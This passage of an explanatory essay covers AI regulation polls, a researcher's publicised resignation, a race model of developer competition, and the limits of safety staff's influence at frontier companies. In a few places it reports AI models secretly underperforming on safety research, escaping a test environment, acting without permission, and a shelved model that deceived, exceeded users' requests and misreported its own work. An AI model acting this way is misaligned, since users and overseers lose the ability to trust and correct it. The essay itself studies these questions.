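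In autumn 2023, during an earlier peak in talk of extinction, US Senator Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI for senators. One dealt with alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Others covered jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and high-impact uses such as health care. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that called for $32 billion a year of federal spending on non-military AI research and development, and proposed few specific restrictions. Catastrophic risks and more immediate ones both seem to have lost more attention to the promotion of AI than to each other.

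Legislation has also gone further on present harms. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. Congress has passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk. In California, many of the AI bills that Newsom signed shortly before vetoing SB 1047 dealt with narrower harms such as deepfakes.

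Developers' own documents show a similar pattern. *Brainrot* searched the reports that seven American and Chinese developers published about their models between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech were prominent from the start and remained so as the companies paid more attention to weapons and hacking. The reports hardly mentioned addiction or the loss of skills, but the companies had also neglected these subjects before catastrophic risk became prominent. The search recorded which subjects came up, so it cannot show how much money or effort the companies put into each.

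Funding for work on present harms has also grown. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects in areas such as democracy, education and work. That averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of the $554 million that the main safety funders gave in 2025. The $554 million was not necessarily taken from work on present harms, because Coefficient Giving might otherwise have spent its share on global health or animal welfare.

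Concern about one kind of risk may help with the other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume this unless there is evidence that two concerns compete. The assumption is weaker when both concerns need the same scarce resource, such as a hearing date or a lobbyist's one request to a senator. A researcher could test it by counting the hearings, bills and staff assigned to each kind of risk before and after a burst of concern about extinction.

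### Most voters want regulation, but few put AI first

Polls in autumn 2026 found broad support for stricter rules. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and frequent AI users (62%) want more. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults think development is too fast and 8% think it too slow.

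In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 62% worried that it could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

But AI ranks far below the cost of living. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not put AI in their top two. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), however, reports another poll in which 35% said AI was among the most important issues for their vote.

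The figures for priority differ partly because the questions do.

| Poll (2026) | What people had to choose | AI | Economic issue, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Their top two issues | 6% | Not given |
| Navigator Research, October | Top five issues for the president and Congress | 21% | Inflation and cost of living, 61% |
| AP-NORC, October | Any issues important to their vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |

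An elected official who ignores a popular but low-priority demand may lose few votes. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and 66% of them want stricter AI rules. If one in 50 of those supporters switched to the other candidate over the issue, the incumbent's lead would shrink by about 2.6 percentage points. That could decide a close race, but most members of Congress have safe seats. Meanwhile, a company with billions of dollars at stake can have a lobbyist work on the issue every week.

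Voters would also struggle to know whom to punish. Labow found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Most people who tell a pollster they want "more regulation" have not chosen between a published safety plan and a ban on releasing dangerous models. Governor Hochul could sign a version of the RAISE Act without the ban and still give voters more regulation. Organised interests can influence details like this most easily.

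EconoTimes reports that 86% of adults in a Quinnipiac University poll supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. That is strong support for a proposal with a stated drawback, although people may accept a delay more readily in a survey than when it affects their own job or savings.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

By early 2026, public talk of an AI apocalypse had faded so much that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy titled a March podcast page *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Coxon revived the topic on September 8 with a post on X announcing his resignation. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lichtenberg compares that figure with 6.1 million for a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic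 in February 2026.

Coxon had no campaign budget, but he had credibility from working at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and several current Anthropic researchers backed him publicly. He left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares, and he told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This helped to answer the suspicion that warnings of extinction are a form of advertising. A campaigner who had never worked for a developer would probably have reached far fewer people with the same words.

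Coxon's timing was also good. Lichtenberg notes that opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March, and that OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment before the employees' letter in July. The article also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The number of views is therefore evidence of how ready people were to listen, but only weak evidence that Coxon was right.

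*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, responded within three days by calling for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill to require a "kill switch". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill.

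A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) had argued a year earlier that warnings of extinction do not produce lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Based on tests of messages on 1,063 people, it recommended talking about nearer harms, such as job losses and damage to mental health. Coxon's post shows that a warning of catastrophe can attract a great deal of attention, but it is less clear whether it can hold that attention.

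The change in public priorities lasted at least a month. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, then to 16% in September and 21% in early October. The share grew by about half a point a month before Coxon's resignation and five points a month around and after it. The polls cannot separate the effect of the resignation from the effects of the hacking incidents, the data centre protests or the election campaign, and monthly results vary by a few points by chance.

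Congress did not keep up. Solender reported that the House had four working days left before the election, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow data centre bill but not on wider regulation. The Senate's bipartisan talks stalled. Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies. The timing suggests that public alarm contributed to the accord, though the hacking incidents explain it at least as well.

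Coxon therefore changed the agenda, in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, but did not win a binding rule. The next test is whether Congress creates the AI committee that Senator Ruben Gallego proposed after the resignation. Before Democrats won their House majority, Lieu had privately suggested the same idea to the party's House leaders, who had not decided whether to pursue it if they won. A committee would give some members and staff a reason to keep working on AI after public attention fades. Some members dislike the idea because it could take work from existing committees.

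## Can safety-minded people gain more influence by working inside the companies?

Safety-minded staff have helped stop a product release and pause some training, but they have had less success when their advice threatened a company's competitive position. Founding a careful company also risks pushing the others to move faster, because it can give them a strong new competitor. People who leave can speak more freely, but one resignation rarely changes what a company builds.

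### The case for working inside

A developer can give safety researchers access to its newest models, enough computing power for large experiments, and colleagues who can quickly put a good idea into a product. This kind of access helped OpenAI's staff discover that one of their models was secretly doing worse work on safety research.

Governments also hear from developers, as they did from the six companies that signed the White House accord, but they sometimes hear from prominent outsiders too. Bengio briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI incidents in autumn 2026, at a meeting where Altman and Amodei gave speeches that he considered very similar to his own.

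Some people go further and start a company. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety, although Nolan reports that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei also played a part. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the company's strategy a "middle way". He thinks that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless.

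Anthropic also hopes that rivals will copy its good practice, an effect it calls a "race to the top". If a careful company succeeds commercially, customers, recruits and regulators may start to expect the same care from its competitors.

Safety policies are the best evidence that safety-minded people can gain more influence by working inside the companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that set out which safeguards it would need before it trained or released more dangerous models. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind published one the following May, when 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised governments that they would publish such policies. California and New York later required the largest developers to have them.

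Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. The evaluators who later became METR had developed the idea, and the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. A company also gives up much less by publishing a policy than by delaying a model. Anthropic has said that it held back an early version of its chatbot in 2022 because it feared starting a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway.

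### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, explain why careful developers might give up their caution. Their model, which a journal published in 2016, has several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

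c − s

wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose a strong team has c = 1.0 and chooses complete safety (s = 1), so its score is 0. A weaker team with c = 0.6 chooses s = 0.3, so its score is 0.3. The weaker team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%. The stronger team can win only if it cuts its safety below 0.7.

At that level, the chance of disaster would be just over 30%, far lower than 70%. This is the strongest argument in the model for a careful company that competes hard. But its rival can respond by dropping every precaution, which raises the rival's score to 0.6. The stronger team must then cut s below 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster above 60%.

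How much the teams skimp on safety depends on how much each would mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues give a team a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures hostility, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the second-best team has to decide whether to chase the leader. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them. To catch a leader with safety s, the second team must accept a safety level of s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to chase as long as

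s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a gap of Δ = 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60% if e = 1 and 20% if e = 0.5. The most capable team wins in both cases, so the danger comes from the precautions it gives up to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance determines each team's capability, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, which makes the largest possible lead in capability worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

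| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

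More surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because a team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut corners. At a conference in November 2026, according to NPR, Altman called the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was a bad thing, but in the model this kind of uncertainty would reduce the risk.

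In the model, each team correctly anticipates the others' safety choices, but real developers may also be unsure how careful their rivals are. Publishing evidence of good safeguards could therefore calm a race even if publishing evidence of rapid progress speeds it up.

### Which assumptions matter

The assumption that safety always slows development helps the pessimists' case most. A reader in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that teams need some safety to build anything that works. Similarly, Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. This reduces the pressure to neglect everyday reliability, but it is less reassuring about rare failures, which can do more damage with a more powerful AI model.

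The model also has a single winner, no regulator, and the same level of hostility between all teams. Real developers can sell competing products for years, and a government can punish a company that cuts corners on safety. Anthropic's strategy depends on changing things the model holds fixed, such as how much the teams mind losing and whether customers reward safety.

If those things do not change, a careful newcomer can make the race more dangerous. Suppose e = 1 and a safety-minded group strengthens the second-best team until the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The chance of disaster then rises from 60% to 70%. By the same logic, a skilled researcher who joins the leading team makes the race safer by widening its lead. Joining a frontier company can therefore help or harm, depending on which company the person joins and what work they do there.

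### OpenAI's board loses to its staff

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal power than any safety team. They could dismiss the chief executive, and their main legal duty was to the organisation's mission, not investors. On November 17, 2023, they fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four who voted to remove him included the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who co-led its research on controlling very advanced AI, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy.

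Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. He returned as chief executive within five days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted against him, left the board.

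A law firm's review later concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Toner has since said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The crisis is therefore a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model, though it better illustrates how a lack of resources can limit formal authority. The directors could legally fire Altman, but Microsoft and the staff could have left them in charge of a company with hardly any employees.

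Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But NPR reports that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Their shares are now worth a great deal, so a long delay could be expensive for them.

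### The promise of 20%

OpenAI promised its "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI planned to spread this over four years but did not say how much the team would get each year, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was keeping its promise.

Leike resigned in May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the team. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the matter told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

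This is stronger evidence against inside influence than the board crisis, because it concerns the computing power that safety researchers had joined the company to use. The team had a famous leader and a publicly promised budget, yet it apparently could not get the chips. A more useful promise would have stated a yearly amount and let someone outside the company check it.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

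The companies have since made some of their promises conditional on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety requirements for dangerous capabilities. The clause allows OpenAI to relax those requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce the change publicly.

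In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training models if its safeguards fell behind. Under the revised policy, the company would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that no one would benefit if Anthropic alone stopped.

Kaplan's argument makes sense within the race model, where a team that stops only lets a rival win. But the original policy was meant to persuade other companies to make the same promise. Both companies have now told competitors that they may respond to recklessness by lowering their own standards, which is the opposite of a race to the top. Staff who relied on a fixed commitment to win internal arguments have lost part of their case.

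### What Coxon and Robinson said when they left

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September 2026 drew much public attention, had worked on training more capable models, not on safety. Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), a Chinese article on recent departures, reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had grasped them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

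Two senior safety researchers who still work at Anthropic backed much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team and was speaking personally, said that the more senior employees were more worried. That month Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must "pace" the development of frontier models, and Altman supported the idea.

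David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later with a different complaint. He had led the safety team's work on transparency, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had worked there for three and a half years. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辭職死諫*, he had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, so he had as much influence over the company's written rules as almost anyone.

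Robinson thought the culture was a bigger problem than the rules. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he considered too dangerous for more capable models. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning so that one mistake could not cause a disaster. He also described an incident in which a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours. He concluded that pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

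OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These are sensible measures, and better monitoring might address the incident Robinson described. But they do not answer his main complaint, that the company rushes from one launch to the next.

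Eight other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind described a similar experience to New York magazine. According to Huxiu's summary of the interviews, they said leaders listened carefully and promised to change, but then did not act. People who quit are more likely than their colleagues to have had bad experiences, so these eight interviews cannot show how often advice from inside a company fails.

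### Should safety researchers leave?

Bengio (2026) appealed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8. He accepts that staff have "vastly more information and resources" than the public and says he is not judging those who stay. But he argues that company safety work is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that each company must reach self-improving AI first because its rivals would be worse.

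Bengio can offer these researchers jobs at LawZero, the nonprofit he runs, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it, which is a lot for a safety group but only about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. He is recruiting from the companies he wants people to leave, so he stands to benefit if they do.

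In his October 2023 essay *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*, Hubinger argued for working with the companies' own policies. He made two claims: that a company would more readily promise to stop under stated conditions than agree to an immediate, indefinite pause, and that governments could later turn such promises into law. Governments have since made companies publish and follow safety plans, which supports the second claim. But Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026, which counts against relying on the first, because a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment just when it starts to matter.

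Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, also says many of his former colleagues feel trapped, because less conscientious people may take over if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton insists that Hubinger, who was his manager, sincerely believes his own estimate of the danger.

The replacement argument is more convincing for safety researchers than for people who make models more capable. When an experienced safety researcher leaves, the company may do less safety work while its other research continues, whereas losing someone like Coxon slows the company a little. Bengio's appeal would therefore probably do more good if it persuaded people who make models more capable, but safety researchers are the most likely to respond.

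In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained why people stay in organisations they believe are doing harm. They think things would get worse if they left, so the more harmful the organisation becomes, the less they feel able to leave. Hirschman used the example of US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Colleagues came to expect their objections and could safely ignore them, partly because the officials never resigned.

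A believable threat to quit can make objections harder to ignore. It works best when many people make it together, partly because a company could not quickly replace several hundred skilled researchers. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped bring back their chief executive by threatening to quit. No comparable group has yet threatened to leave unless a company delays a model.

Benton took a middle course between staying at Anthropic and protesting by joining METR, where he can use what he learned at Anthropic to assess developers from outside. He thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace would be a success, but that companies that agreed to do so could face claims under competition law. A government could remove that obstacle, but a company employee cannot.

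Some people leave a company and later return with more authority. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, left in 2021 to found an independent research group and later worked for the US government's AI safety institute. 华尔街见闻 reports that in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and a committee with final approval over safety decisions. He wrote at the time that AI's rapid acceleration carried a risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Few people who leave have the reputation to return at that level.

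### Anthropic's break with former allies

Anthropic hired many of its early employees from the safety community, but by the time it went public in November 2026, some of that community's prominent members had openly turned against it. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI. Coxon was one of the speakers.

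In the race model, the leading team's precautions determine the risk, so a developer with excellent models can be the most dangerous even if it talks the most about safety and is more careful than its rivals. Critics can also reasonably worry that Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit people who would otherwise refuse to work on frontier AI.

Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company also told Nolan that it has sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown to more than 5,000 employees. A company of that size inevitably hires people who care less about its founding purpose. The five sources may not represent the staff as a whole.

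Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision. A spokesperson said the company had tried to prove that a careful developer could also succeed commercially, and to get its rivals to compete on safety. At the stock exchange, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and would stay under human control. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

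Supporters and critics of the strategy can cite the same facts. Anthropic has succeeded commercially and rivals have adopted several of its practices, but the race has also become faster. Nobody can judge the strategy conclusively without knowing what OpenAI and Google would have done if Anthropic had not existed, and that can't be observed. Amodei's promise is easier to test. It will have cost the company something if Anthropic holds back a finished model while a competitor releases a similar one, and Anthropic's share price falls as a result.

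### What would show that insiders changed a decision?

The best evidence that safety-minded employees influenced a company would be a dated record of what the company planned, who objected and why, and what it did instead. The change should also cost the company money or slow it down. If a new law, a lawsuit or bad publicity could explain the change equally well, the record is only weak evidence.

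The training pauses in summer 2026 meet part of this standard. The July letter from developers' employees eventually had more than 1,300 signatures. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But the incidents alone gave them a good reason to pause. On August 28 OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, so its pause was either short or partial.

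The best documented example is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model showed what the company considered a high level of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model on a test of whether it stayed within its authorised task and another of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

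This case involved a launch plan, a specific finding from the safety staff and a costly change. But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and has not described the internal discussion. Executives may have agreed with the safety team immediately. They also had other reasons to cancel, since customers do not want a deceptive assistant and the hacking incidents had already damaged the company's reputation. The case is good evidence that internal safety tests can stop a release, but not that safety staff can overrule executives who want to go ahead.

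Robinson resigned within a week of the cancellation, so even a clear success for the safety team did not convince him that the company was careful enough. Jasper Jackson argued in Transformer that scrapping the model looked right but that OpenAI should not have been the one to decide. If the committee that Christiano joined blocks a release against the chief executive's wishes, a public record of the vote would be much stronger evidence of inside influence than the Astra case.
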